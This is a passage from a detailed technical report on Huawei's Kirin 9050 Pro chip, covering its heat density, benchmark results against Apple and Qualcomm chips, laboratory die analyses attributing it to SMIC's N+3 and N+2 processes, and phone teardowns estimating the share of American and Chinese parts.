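The measurements support her claim for the case she chose, in which the new chip does the same work as the old one. In that case, the CPU core uses 59% of the old core's power on 62.5% of its area, so it gives off slightly less heat per square millimetre (5.6%). She also reports that the method failed at first for the digital signal processor, which handles tasks such as audio. It used 25% less power but shrank by 40%, so its heat per square millimetre rose by 24%. According to Li Jia, Huawei has fixed this in the design for next year's Kirin.

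The answer is weaker when the chip runs at full speed. The 13% higher clock speed requires the old voltage of 1.1 V, so the chip cannot combine it with the 41% power saving. By the formula above, a core at 3.1 GHz and 1.1 V uses about 9% more power than its predecessor at top speed, on 62.5% of the area. That is roughly 75% more heat per square millimetre. He Tingbo accepts the general point, writing that "τ is a time law, not a joule law". A designer who uses all the saved time to raise the clock speed may end up with a hotter chip.

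This may not be a serious fault, because phones usually run at top speed only in short bursts, and the surrounding material can absorb the heat. But the September paper does not show that a folded chip stays cool under every load. Phoenix also noted that removing heat from the lower layer remains a problem even though total power has fallen.

### Tests of the finished phones

Geekerwan published its test of the Mate XT 2 within days of the phone going on sale. It used Geekbench 7, a program that runs a set of common computing tasks and gives one score for a single core and another for all cores together. Phoenix reported these results:

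| Processor | Introduced | Single-core | Multi-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

The new Kirin scores 14% higher than the Kirin 9030 Pro with one core and 20% higher with all cores. The single-core gain is close to the 13% increase in clock speed, which supports Huawei's figure for the clock. Both gains are well below the 24% and 52% that Huawei announced at the launch. Those figures may be relative to the older Kirin 9020, as the 42% was, in which case the test does not contradict them. Buyers who took "previous generation" to mean the Kirin 9030 Pro would still get a smaller gain than they expected.

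These scores probably understate the chip's performance. Geekbench 7 had no version adapted to Huawei's own operating system, which limited the speed of the large and medium cores. The phone's thin folding body also makes cooling harder. Phoenix's article estimates that the chip's real performance is 10–15% higher. Even with 15% added, its multi-core score would be about 9,400, still below the A19 Pro's, and its single-core score would be about 2,080, far below the A17 Pro's.

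The same article mentions a possible multi-core loss of up to 35%, based on data from another program. Correcting for a loss that large would put the Kirin well above the A19 Pro, which is hard to believe given the other results. The Kirin 9030 also had low scores before its release, which a leaker quoted by Notebookcheck attributed to the chip not running at full speed. If the operating system slowed both Kirin generations about equally, the comparison between them is more reliable than the comparison with Apple's chip.

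Geekerwan's power measurements agree well with Huawei's. Geekerwan found that the CPU used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same frequency. Huawei's 41% saving is for equal performance, which the new core reaches at a 9% lower frequency. The lower frequency alone turns a 30% saving into about 36%, and the slightly lower voltage it allows can account for most of the rest. With all cores in use, the chip was almost exactly as efficient as the Dimensity 9400, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process. This is a remarkable result for a 7 nm-class chip and the best outside evidence that Huawei's redesign works.

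The test cannot show how much of the improvement is due to folding. Huawei attributes the whole difference to the new architecture because it used no new lithography. But a year of production experience can improve a process even if its name stays the same, and small changes to the cores or caches also affect the results. Only Huawei could make a proper comparison, by building the same processor both flat and folded. Geekerwan's findings count against the idea that a newer process explains the gain. Bùi reports that one die appears to come from SMIC's N+3, like the whole Kirin 9030 Pro, and the other from the older N+2.

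There is less evidence about graphics. In games running at their full frame rate, the Kirin performed about as well as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite of 2024 and used considerably less power. The lower power use is encouraging, but these tests reveal little about top speed because both chips were reaching the games' limits. The phones' different operating systems may also account for some of the difference. The test results Phoenix reported do not include the NPU's power use, so Huawei's most impressive figure, the 66%, still rests on the company's own measurements.

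### How far behind Apple and Qualcomm?

The American research firm Bernstein estimated in September that the new chip had narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to about three. Kuai Keji's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026) reports that the chip beat the 2023 A17 Pro in the multi-core test of Geekbench 6, an earlier version of the program. Bernstein called the chip an underestimated breakthrough and, like Geekerwan, found a multi-core gain of about 20% over the Kirin 9030 Pro. It also reported 39% more graphics performance, but warned that heat and yield remain difficult in mass production. The article also lists the power savings of 66%, 58% and 41%, but these are He Tingbo's figures, not a second measurement.

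Three years is a fair estimate of the Kirin's gap to Apple in multi-core performance, where Geekerwan measured it 5% ahead of the A17 Pro. But the Kirin has nine CPU cores, according to Geekbench results for the Mate 90 Pro Max reported in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro čipset pokazao šta može i gde pripada* (Čavić, 2026), while the A17 Pro has six. Single-core performance matters a good deal for opening apps and loading web pages, and there the Kirin scores a third lower than the A17 Pro, so the gap to Apple is clearly more than three years.

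The Kirin is even further behind current chips. It reaches 81% of the A19 Pro's multi-core score but only 53% of its single-core score, and Apple has since introduced the A20 Pro, which iXBT (2026) described as still far ahead. Geekerwan's table doesn't include Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, from 2025. Wccftech reported that the A19 Pro was only 4.5% faster than this Snapdragon on a single core in Geekbench 6, so the Kirin should have a little over half the Snapdragon's single-core speed. With all cores, the Snapdragon was faster than the A19 Pro but used 61% more power.

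The chip has good efficiency and multi-core speed but slow individual cores, as one would expect from a clever design on an old process. If Huawei had obtained chips made on a current foreign process, it would have had little reason to settle for 3.1 GHz, about the speed its TSMC-made Kirin 9000 already reached in 2020.

Bernstein's estimate concerns the finished chips. In May, Fortune (2026) estimated that Huawei and its partner SMIC were about five years behind TSMC in manufacturing. The two estimates use different measures and can't simply be subtracted, but it makes sense that the manufacturing gap is larger. Huawei has made up some of the difference by using two dies where Apple uses one. TSMC can also stack dies. According to Tian Feng, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the method a major breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which he said had worked on such techniques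 for nearly ten years.

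## Laboratory examinations of the chip

Huawei has not named the factory that makes the Kirin 9050 Pro, and speed tests cannot identify it. Laboratories can get much closer by cutting a processor open and measuring it. Two groups, Geekerwan and the chip analysts Kurnal Insights, had published images of the new chip's interior by early October 2026. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis have measured the previous flagship, the Kirin 9030 Pro, far more thoroughly, but neither seems to have published an examination of the 9050 Pro by early December. Much of the evidence about who makes the new chip therefore comes from its predecessor.

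### How analysts identify a chip's maker

An analyst first takes the processor off the phone's circuit board and removes the packaging and memory. Grinding away the wiring then exposes the circuits underneath. The heise online article *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that TechInsights examined a Kirin 9030 this way. Under an optical microscope, caches appear as regular fields of identical cells. Processor cores look more irregular, but the same core often appears several times.

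Such photographs help identify the designer because companies reuse their layouts. STEEL Team and colleagues compared the Kirin 9030 with the 9020 and found the middle-sized CPU core almost unchanged in design but about 22% smaller. Code names help too. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series Floorplan* (2026) lists the die as Hi36D0, in the same series as Hi36A0, the code for the Kirin 9000s in TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*.

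Neither a chip's layout nor its code identifies the factory that made it, since Huawei can move a design from one foundry to another. For example, TechInsights reports in its *Exploratory Analysis* that the Kirin 8000 appears closely related to the Kirin 985 from 2020 but has a smaller die. It had to examine the chip further to determine its foundry and process.

To identify the foundry that made a chip, analysts cut very thin slices through the die and send a beam of electrons through them. The images are sharp enough to measure pitches, the distances from one transistor fin, gate or wire to the next. A foundry's process largely fixes the pitches of the lowest layers, so they recur in different customers' chips. Designers have more freedom in the upper layers. One matching pitch is weak evidence, because the gates are 57 nm apart on both SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6. Analysts can distinguish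 these two processes by the vertical wires just above the gates, which are 38 nm apart on N+3 and 57 nm apart on N6.

SMIC does not publish these dimensions, so analysts have to compare each new chip with older ones. TechInsights identified N+2 in the Kirin 9000s in 2023, and Yole Group examined the same chip with its own microscopes and X-ray equipment. N+3 closely resembles N+2. STEEL Team and colleagues found that both have a 44 nm pitch in the fourth wiring layer, pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm in the two thickest layers, and an unusual ratio of three wires to every two gates.

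The method has pitfalls. Many of the images in that study are only 320 to 560 nm wide, whereas the die is more than a centimetre across. The analysts meant to cut one slice through the GPU's logic, and at first they mistook its odd pattern of fins for an unusual type of logic cell. X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies the chemical elements in a sample, showed that they had cut into the adjacent memory. They also caution that the absolute sizes of the smallest features are approximate and that the differences between the two processes are more reliable.

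### The Kirin 9030 as a baseline

In December 2025, TechInsights confirmed that SMIC had made the Kirin 9030 on its N+3 process, which it found "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights has since published two more detailed reports. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) covers the chip's structure and materials. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of masks, the patterned plates through which the factory projects each layer. Only subscribers can see the detailed measurements.

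SemiAnalysis made many of its own measurements public in June 2026. For comparison, it also cut open MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. Some of the N+2 values below follow from the percentage changes that STEEL Team and colleagues give:

| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
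| Lowest wires (M0), pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Second layer (M1), pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Third layer (M2), pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The densities come from the sizes of two common circuits, a simple two-input logic gate (weighted 60%) and a flip-flop (40%), rather than from a count across a whole chip. By this measure, N+3 is 5% denser than N6.

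SMIC reached that density partly with layout tricks. It shortens the cells by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas N6 puts it to the side. Like TSMC, it leaves one gate's width between neighbouring cells instead of two. The 32.5 nm wire pitch attracted the most attention because it is narrower than that of Intel's current 18A chips. However, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) points out that N+3 is still 38% less dense than 18A.

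SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in chip teardowns. In the study, the first public report from its new laboratory in Oregon, it advertises custom teardowns and criticizes its rival TechInsights for underinvesting. Both firms attribute the Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 process, and their agreement is more convincing because either would profit from exposing a wrong identification by the other.

### Double and quadruple patterning

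The 32.5 nm pitch also reveals something about how SMIC works. In theory, the finest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

minimum pitch = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a theoretical minimum pitch of about 71 nm for a single exposure. Factories need some margin in practice, so the fifth to seventh wiring layers on N+3, with pitches of 80 to 82 nm, are about at the limit.

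The factory can make finer lines with double patterning. It prints a row of ridges 80 nm apart and covers them with a thin film. It then etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides of the ridges, and removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls, so the pitch is now 40 nm. In quadruple patterning, the factory uses these walls as the ridges for a second round, which halves the pitch again.

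Making wires at a 32.5 nm pitch with double patterning would require printing ridges 65 nm apart, below the theoretical limit of 71 nm. Quadruple patterning can start with ridges 130 nm apart, which are easy to print. The next two layers have wire pitches of 38 and 40 nm, so double patterning is enough for them, with starting pitches of 76 and 80 nm. The widths of the lowest wires also suggest quadruple patterning. STEEL Team and colleagues found that they alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, as one would expect if each group of four wires comes from the same printed ridge.

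However, an EUV machine could print a 32.5 nm pitch without the second round. Inferring quadruple patterning from pitch alone therefore assumes that SMIC has only DUV machines. From their images, the analysts could only distinguish double from quadruple patterning. They did not try to establish which wavelength the factory used for any layer.

The second round adds cost and risk, and TSMC does not need it for the corresponding wires on N6. SMIC would need it for more layers if it shrank its process again. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's N5, which dates from 2020, but would need wires 35 nm apart in the third layer, too close together for double patterning. This limit helps explain why Huawei turned to stacking.

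### Inside the Kirin 9050 Pro

Kurnal published photographs of the new chip on 30 September 2026. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), reports that the photographs show two dies, each measuring 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or 120.65 mm². The Kirin 9030 Pro has a single die of about 140 mm², so the new chip takes up less room in the phone but contains over 70% more silicon. The measured area of each die is close to the roughly 110 mm² that Huawei's 50 million connections would fill.

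Geekerwan's laboratory sliced through the stack, and the channel reconstructed the interior in 3D. According to Bùi, the slice shows direct copper-to-copper joints between the metal layers of the two dies, which confirms that Huawei's partners used hybrid bonding. Geekerwan also counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias in the lower die. Designers must leave a small gap between each via and the nearest transistors, because the copper strains the surrounding silicon. These gaps take up about 8% of the lower die's usable area, an average of roughly 120 µm² per via.

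According to Bùi, SMIC made the die with the computing circuits on its N+3 process and the other die on the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Bùi equates N+2 with TSMC's N6, which is generous, since N+2 is about 14% less dense based on the figures in the table. IT Home credits the same identification of the two processes to a social media user, Taog_1575, who based it on Kurnal's photographs. It is unclear whether Geekerwan reached its conclusion independently.

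An ordinary photograph can show the size of a familiar block, but it cannot show gates 57 nm apart, because visible light has wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nm. A 128-kilobyte piece of the system-level cache takes up 0.0477 mm² in the Kirin 9020, made on N+2, and 0.0392 mm² in the Kirin 9030, made on N+3. Finding pieces of the larger size on the lower die would be good reason to suspect N+2.

But a cache's area also depends on its design. In the Kirin 9020, a piece of another cache with the same capacity takes up 0.0513 mm² on the same process. Electron-microscope measurements like those for the Kirin 9030 would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published any for the 9050 Pro. The attributions to N+3 and N+2 are therefore plausible, but less certain than the attribution of the Kirin 9030 to N+3.

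They also fit awkwardly with Huawei's claim, reported by Levi Li (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, that it raised density by 55% "at the same process node". If the lower die comes from N+2, half the silicon is on an older process than the Kirin 9030 Pro's. Huawei may count both processes as the same 7 nm class, in which case its wording is loose but the achievement is no smaller.

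### How much logic does the lower die hold?

Huawei says it folds the chip's logic, but IT Home describes Kurnal's photographs as showing one die for computing logic and another for memory and caches. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, Downing (2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output (the circuits that communicate with other chips) and asks how much logic Huawei has stacked. If it has stacked very little, the chip is closer to AMD's processors with stacked cache than Huawei's papers suggest.

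Xu Songyu, Huawei's product manager for phone chips, rejected the idea that LogicFolding merely stacks finished chips. In Kuai Keji's *麒麟2027已就绪 测试结果符合预期* (2026), Xu says the engineers plan the circuits in three dimensions from the start and design the dies together as if they were one chip. Xu's explanation doesn't include the lower die's share of the logic.

Parts of Bùi's account support each side. The lower, secondary die holds the cache, the input/output and the circuits that generate clock signals, but each major block spans both dies. In the fastest CPU core, for example, most of the calculating circuits sit above the first- and second-level caches, and Bùi reports a similar division for the GPU, the NPU, the image processor and the modem. A block can therefore span both dies even if hardly any of its calculating circuits are on the lower one.

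Huawei still divides its chip more finely than AMD does. AMD stacks extra third-level cache, which several cores share, while Huawei has moved memory that belongs to a single core. A core reads its first-level cache constantly, and the wires to that cache can easily limit the core's clock speed. Putting the cache directly beneath the circuits that use it could give much of the benefit Huawei describes without moving many logic gates.

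Huawei's figures also suggest that it folded only part of the chip. Splitting a square block evenly over two layers halves its footprint and shortens its sides by about 29%, so a typical wire should shrink by about as much. TrendForce (2026) reports that Huawei's wires in a typical core can become 20% shorter, and some critical paths up to 70% shorter. That fits a design in which Huawei rearranged the most important routes and left many others unchanged.

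A proper answer would require adding up the area of each type of circuit on the lower die. TechInsights did this for an earlier chip in *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis*, which gives separate totals for logic, memory, input/output and analogue circuits. Even then, an analyst could reasonably count some of a cache's area as logic, because it contains the circuits that select and read the memory cells. The evidence published so far favours Downing's description of the lower die, but it also supports Xu's point that Huawei designed the two dies as one processor.

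### Counting the transistors

With Kurnal's measurements, one can turn Huawei's density into a number of transistors:

238 million per mm² × 120.65 mm² ≈ 28.7 billion

The transistor count averages only about 119 million per mm² across the 241.3 mm² of silicon in both dies. Multiplying the Kirin 9030 Pro's density of 155 million per mm² by its area of about 140 mm² gives 21.7 billion transistors. By Huawei's way of counting, the new chip has about a third more transistors on over 70% more silicon.

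It would be wrong to compare the 119 million with SemiAnalysis's 113.4 million for N+3 and conclude that the process has become denser. Huawei and SemiAnalysis use different formulas. For the Kirin 9030 Pro, Huawei gives 155 million transistors per mm² where SemiAnalysis gives 113.4 million, yet they hardly disagree about the chip's dimensions. With SemiAnalysis's measurements of the gate pitch and cell height, Huawei's formula gives

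2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million per mm²

which is within 1% of Huawei's figure.

The difference arises because Huawei's formula assumes two working transistors under every gate position, but real circuits need some space between logic gates. The simple logic gate in SemiAnalysis's measure has four transistors at two gate positions, plus a third position that separates it from its neighbour. Huawei's formula would count six transistors in the same space. Comparing Huawei's 155 million with the 107.7 million for TSMC's N6 would make SMIC's process look 44% denser, when the real difference is about 5%.

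Kurnal (2025) estimated that MediaTek's Dimensity 9500, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3 nm process, has about 27 billion transistors on a single 136.1 mm² die. Kurnal calculates density by the same rule as SemiAnalysis, and by that rule the Kirin has only about 21 billion. The Kirin's higher figure of 28.7 billion follows a different rule, so it can't be compared directly with Kurnal's estimate. TSMC's process can therefore fit more transistors on one die than Huawei gets from two, even though Huawei's two dies have nearly 80% more silicon in total.

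All these totals are rough, partly because cache and logic differ in transistor density. The cache blocks in the Kirin 9020 have about 130 million transistors per mm², assuming six per bit, compared with 93 million for N+2 logic. If the lower die is mostly cache, a formula for logic will give a poor estimate of its transistor count.

KOCPC's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026) wrongly presents the spacing of the joints between the dies as a process node that surpasses those of TSMC and Intel. That spacing is 46 times the pitch of N+3's finest wires and is unrelated to transistor size.

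### The factory and its machines

The examinations leave little doubt that Huawei designed the main blocks of its recent Kirin chips. They are less informative about small circuits it may have licensed. An analyst can recognise a large CPU core by comparing it with photographs of other chips, but might find it hard to distinguish a Synopsys memory interface from one that Huawei designed. Such interfaces would be among the input/output circuits on the lower die, the part of the new chip that Huawei has said least about.

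SMIC is by far the most likely manufacturer of both dies. Analysts attribute them to processes that SMIC developed, and SMIC made the Kirin 9030 Pro. But pitches identify a process, which more than one factory may use. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong at the government's direction. Once Hua Hong makes chips with the same dimensions, microscope images may no longer be enough to distinguish them from SMIC's. This would make little difference to the claim about US-made components, because both foundries are Chinese.

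The origin of the machines used to make the chip is a much bigger gap in the evidence. A microscope can show a trench cut by an etching machine, but American and Chinese machines can cut the same trench. Spectroscopy can identify the metal in a wire but not who built the equipment that deposited it. The images do show that SMIC relies heavily on deposition and etching, since each round of multi-patterning needs both. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both US companies, are strong in these steps, which makes the origin of SMIC's machines more important.

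Laboratory examination offers only a faint clue about the design software. TSMC offers N6 customers one set of standard cells for high density and another for high speed, but STEEL Team and colleagues found a single set in the Kirin 9030. They think this probably reflects SMIC's smaller customer base and the limits of Chinese design software. Either factor alone could explain the single set, and a chip laid out with Cadence's tools could look the same under the microscope.

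## Phone teardowns: where the other parts come from

The processor is a modest share of what goes into a Huawei phone. Electronics360's *TechInsights Teardown* (2026) lists estimated costs of about $90 for the Kirin 9020, $179 for the display, and $117 for working memory and storage in the Mate XTs, the direct predecessor of the Mate XT 2. Checking whether a whole phone is free of American parts requires taking it apart and identifying every one. Several laboratories tried this with an earlier Huawei flagship and got different answers.

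### The Mate 30 episode of 2019

Huawei launched the Mate 30 series in September 2019, four months after the US government put it on the Entity List. The Swiss bank UBS and Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo teardown laboratory, examined a Mate 30 and found no American parts. The Wall Street Journal reported this in early December, and other outlets quickly repeated it. CDRinfo hedged in its headline, *Huawei's Mate 30 Smartphone Seems to Include no American Chips* (2019), while Android Authority stated the finding as fact in *The HUAWEI Mate 30 contains no US parts* (2019).

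The finding was plausible. According to Telecompaper's *Huawei's Mate 30 smartphone contains no US parts* (2019), Huawei had replaced power amplifiers from Qorvo or Skyworks with its own HiSilicon chips and bought other chips from the Dutch company NXP.

However, other teardowns found American parts in the Mate 30 Pro 5G. TechInsights' *Introducing the Kirin 990 5G* lists two audio amplifiers from Cirrus Logic, two switches from Texas Instruments and a radio module from Qualcomm. Electronics360 reported that the research firm IHS Markit also found a Cirrus Logic amplifier, as well as a radio switch from Peregrine, a San Diego company owned by Murata of Japan.

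Both sides may have been right about the phones they opened. iFixit's *Huawei Mate 30 Pro Teardown* covers the 4G version and shows an empty spot on the circuit board where the 5G version apparently has an extra radio module, a kind of part that often comes from American companies. According to 24 Kanal, Huawei representatives claimed in 2019 that the Mate 30 Pro had no American parts, but the UBS and Fomalhaut finding that made headlines concerned the Mate 30.

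Later estimates for the Mate 30 also disagree, though they come from the same laboratory. In May 2020 Fomalhaut and the newspaper Nikkei put the American share of the 5G version's parts at about 1% by value, according to KrASIA's *Huawei teardown shows US ban made company turn to Chinese parts*. CnTechPost's *Huawei hardware has resilience against U.S. sanctions, report says* (2020) gives 1.5% for the 4G version. A year later, Nikkei Asia's *Chinese components double to 60% in new Huawei smartphone* put the Mate 30's American share at 2.6%, from two kinds of chip. The differences may come from the versions examined, the prices assumed or better identification of small parts. A finding of zero from one phone did not hold for the whole series.

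Huawei's next phones also contained American parts. Gizchina's *The Huawei Mate 30 5G has only 1% American components* reports that a teardown of the 2020 P40 Pro found parts from Skyworks, Qorvo and Qualcomm. The Mate 40E of March 2021 had six kinds of American chip, and their share of the phone's value had risen to 5.2%. Fomalhaut's director, Minatake Kashio, told Nikkei Asia that Huawei had possibly used chips it stockpiled before the sanctions. Huawei could also have bought some American parts legally, since the Commerce Department had begun to license some exports to the company in November 2019, according to ETCentric's *Huawei’s New Flagship Smartphone Contains No U.S. Parts* (2019).

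### How a teardown assigns parts to countries

An analyst removes the metal shields from the circuit board, photographs each chip and compares the markings with known products. Large chips often carry a maker's name or a full part number, but a radio filter may have room for only a few characters. Fomalhaut Techno Solutions' *5G Base Station & Smartphone* (2020), for example, attributes a part marked "P5 Lb" to Murata, and labels its identification of another phone's main processor an "assumption".

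The analyst then assigns each part to its supplier's home country and estimates its market price. A country's share by value is

share = price of all parts from that country's companies / price of all parts in the phone

This measure depends heavily on a few expensive parts. Fomalhaut estimated the cost of the Mate 40E at $367, of which the display made up nearly 30%. Huawei's switch from a Samsung display to one from the Chinese company BOE could alone explain almost all of the rise in the Chinese share from 30.0% to 56.6%. The six kinds of American chip together cost about $19. A phone could easily contain several American parts and still have an American share that rounds to 1%.

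A country's share of a phone's parts can be very different by number than by value. For the Mate 30 Pro 5G, CnTechPost's *Huawei Mate 30 Pro 5G teardown* (2019) reports that Japanese companies supplied 88.4% of the parts but only 31.6% of the value. The American share was 2.6% by number and 9.5% by value, well above Fomalhaut's estimates for the ordinary Mate 30.

Each country's share of a phone's value also changes with market prices. In the cost lists that Electronics360 publishes from TechInsights' teardowns, 16 GB of the same type of working memory costs $27 in the Mate 60 Pro+, $37 in the Pura X and $69 in the Mate XTs. If the memory is Korean, such a price rise increases South Korea's share even if Huawei keeps the same suppliers.

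A part may not be made in its supplier's home country. The count in CnTechPost treats the Kirin 990 as Chinese because Huawei designed it, although TSMC manufactured it in Taiwan. NXP is Dutch but has chip factories in Arizona and Texas, so a part that counts as Dutch could be US-made. Teardowns usually identify a part's supplier, which is closer to what most readers want to know than where the part was made.

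Some parts have no recognisable marking. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 BRA-AL00 Smartphone* attributes 8 of the phone's 27 major chips to HiSilicon, but lists the makers of the radio transceiver and one radio module as "unknown". Both carry codes that match no known product. One unidentified chip hardly affects a country's share by value, but it prevents a laboratory from ruling out American parts.

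Identifying such a part can take a lot of work. In *HUAWEI MATE70PRO+ CIS&UFS ANALYSIS*, Kurnal (2025) cut open the Mate 70 Pro Plus's main camera sensor and a purchased SmartSens sensor to test a rumour that the phone used a sensor from SmartSens, a Chinese company. The two dies had the same length and width, the same 166 contact pads and the same number of wiring layers, and their thicknesses differed by only 3 nm. The only other differences were the colour filter and the number of pads in use. This is strong evidence that Huawei uses a customised SmartSens sensor.

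Kurnal could identify the same phone's memory less easily because its markings were coded. Kurnal suggested that the storage chips might come from Kioxia, a Japanese company, based on their number of layers. Kurnal had "too little data" to analyse the working memory properly, but thought it looked "a bit like Micron's". Nobody seems to have ruled that out. If it is Micron's, Huawei was still putting American memory on top of a Kirin processor in late 2024.

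### Chinese and foreign shares since 2020

Fomalhaut and Nikkei have published the longest series of estimates:

| Phone | Released | Chinese share by value | American share by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 30, 5G version (2020 estimate) | 2019 | 42% | about 1% |
| Mate 30 (2021 estimate) | 2019 | 30% | 2.6% |
| Mate 40E | 2021 | 57% | 5.2% |
| Mate 60 Pro | 2023 | 47% | no figure reported |
| Mate 70 Pro | 2024 | 57% | no figure reported |
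| Pura 80 Pro | 2025 | 57% | no figure reported |

Huawei clearly moved away from American suppliers with the Mate 60 Pro. Yuan reports in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro teardown reveals 47% Chinese parts in phone* that Chinese companies replaced Synaptics, the American supplier of the Mate 40 Pro's touch panel components. According to The Business Standard's *Huawei phone shows China is replacing US suppliers of 5G tech*, TechInsights found radio switches from Maxscend and power amplifiers from OnMicro, both Chinese companies, where phones usually have parts from Skyworks and Qorvo. The change in radio parts is stronger evidence of this shift than the phone's overall share of Chinese parts, because radio parts were among the hardest American products for Huawei to replace.

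But much of the phone was still foreign. Fomalhaut estimated that South Korea supplied 36% of the phone's $422 in parts, up five percentage points from the Mate 40 Pro, partly because Huawei had switched from Sony to Samsung for the camera sensor. Japan's share fell from 19% to 1%. Countries other than China, South Korea and Japan, including the United States, supplied the remaining 16% or so, about $68.

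After the Pura 70 was released in 2024, Chinese media falsely reported that Fomalhaut had found over 90% of its parts to be Chinese. Kashio told the South China Morning Post that the company had not received the phone (*Japanese researcher denies conducting teardown analysis of Huawei Pura 70 smartphone*). iFixit and TechSearch International opened a Pura 70 Pro and found more Chinese parts than before, including a storage chip that HiSilicon had probably packaged, according to BTW Media. Even if HiSilicon packaged the chip, another company may have made the memory dies inside it.

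Nikkei Asia's *Huawei boosts ratio of Chinese parts in new smartphones to 60%* gives the Chinese share of parts in the Mate 70 Pro and Pura 80 Pro. Kashio said that "key components are almost entirely Chinese produced", which is hard to reconcile with the Pura 80 Pro's parts, since about $163 of their $380 value, or 43%, is foreign. Kashio may have meant only the processor, memory and display. The article does not list the foreign parts.

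It also puts the Chinese share of a comparable 2023 phone at 32%, although the same partners had published 47% for the Mate 60 Pro. For 2020 it gives 19%, while the earlier report implies 29% for the Mate 40 Pro. Fomalhaut may have compared different phones or changed how it classifies parts. The Chinese share rose from 2023 to 2024 by either measure, but the increase is 10 percentage points if the 2023 share was 47% and 25 if it was 32%.

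No comparable estimate seems to be public for the Mate 80 series of late 2025. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) describes the screen, cameras and battery but does not name their suppliers. The firm's full report on the Mate 80 Pro includes cost data, according to TechInsights' *Summary* (2026), but is available only to paying customers.

### Samsung and CXMT memory in the Mate 80

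Of these parts, working memory matters most to the claim about the Kirin 9050 Pro, because in many phones it shares a package with the processor. The best recent evidence comes from SemiAnalysis's teardown of the Mate 80 Pro and Mate 80 Pro Max.

In the Mate 80 Pro, STEEL Team and colleagues found 12 GB of Samsung memory in two stacks of four dies each. They identified the exact product, K4L2E165YD, and photographed Samsung's mark on the silicon, which is much better evidence than a code on the outside of a package. Samsung has made this generation of memory in volume only since 2022, so it can't be left over from the stock Huawei built up before the 2020 sanctions. It is unclear how the memory reached Huawei.

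The Mate 80 Pro Max units the team bought had 16 GB of memory, made by Samsung in some phones and by the Chinese company CXMT in others. The CXMT package carried a date code for the 45th week of 2025, in early November, a few weeks before the phone went on sale. The analysts X-rayed the package to estimate the size of the dies, and the amount of memory per square millimetre matched what they knew of CXMT's latest process. They consider that process roughly one generation behind the one Samsung used.

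Two customers can thus buy the same model on the same day and get memory from different countries. A teardown shows the parts in one phone, so a laboratory would have to open quite a few to learn how often Huawei uses each supplier. Mixed supply may explain why Nikkei Asia reported a switch from imported memory to CXMT's in the Mate 70 Pro and Pura 80 Pro, while SemiAnalysis found Samsung memory in the newer Mate 80 Pro.

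Storage also comes from a mix of Chinese and foreign suppliers. Nikkei reported in the same article that Huawei had switched to China's Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). TechInsights found storage from South Korea's SK Hynix in the Pura X, according to Electronics360's *TechInsights Teardown* (2025), and in the Mate XTs six months later.

A phone with Samsung memory and SK Hynix storage can be free of American parts without being all-Chinese, a difference that press reports often blur. Huawei could eliminate American parts by buying from South Korean, Japanese or German suppliers, and a good part of its progress since 2019 came this way. For example, Chinascope notes that SK Hynix had already replaced Micron in the Mate 30 Pro 5G.

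### The Mate XT 2 and the Mate 90 Pro Max

Yang Changshun, who posts teardowns on the Chinese social network Weibo, opened a Mate XT 2 right after the launch. According to TransMedia's *Desarman un Mate XT 2 y queda al descubierto el mayor golpe* (2026), the teardown showed the display, memory, circuit board and processor. Yang pointed out that the Kirin 9050 Pro is marked "2035", like earlier Kirin chips. In an ordinary date code, this would mean the 35th week of 2020, six years before the chip came out. Huawei evidently doesn't use the marking to show when it made the chip, so package markings are weak evidence of what the chip contains.

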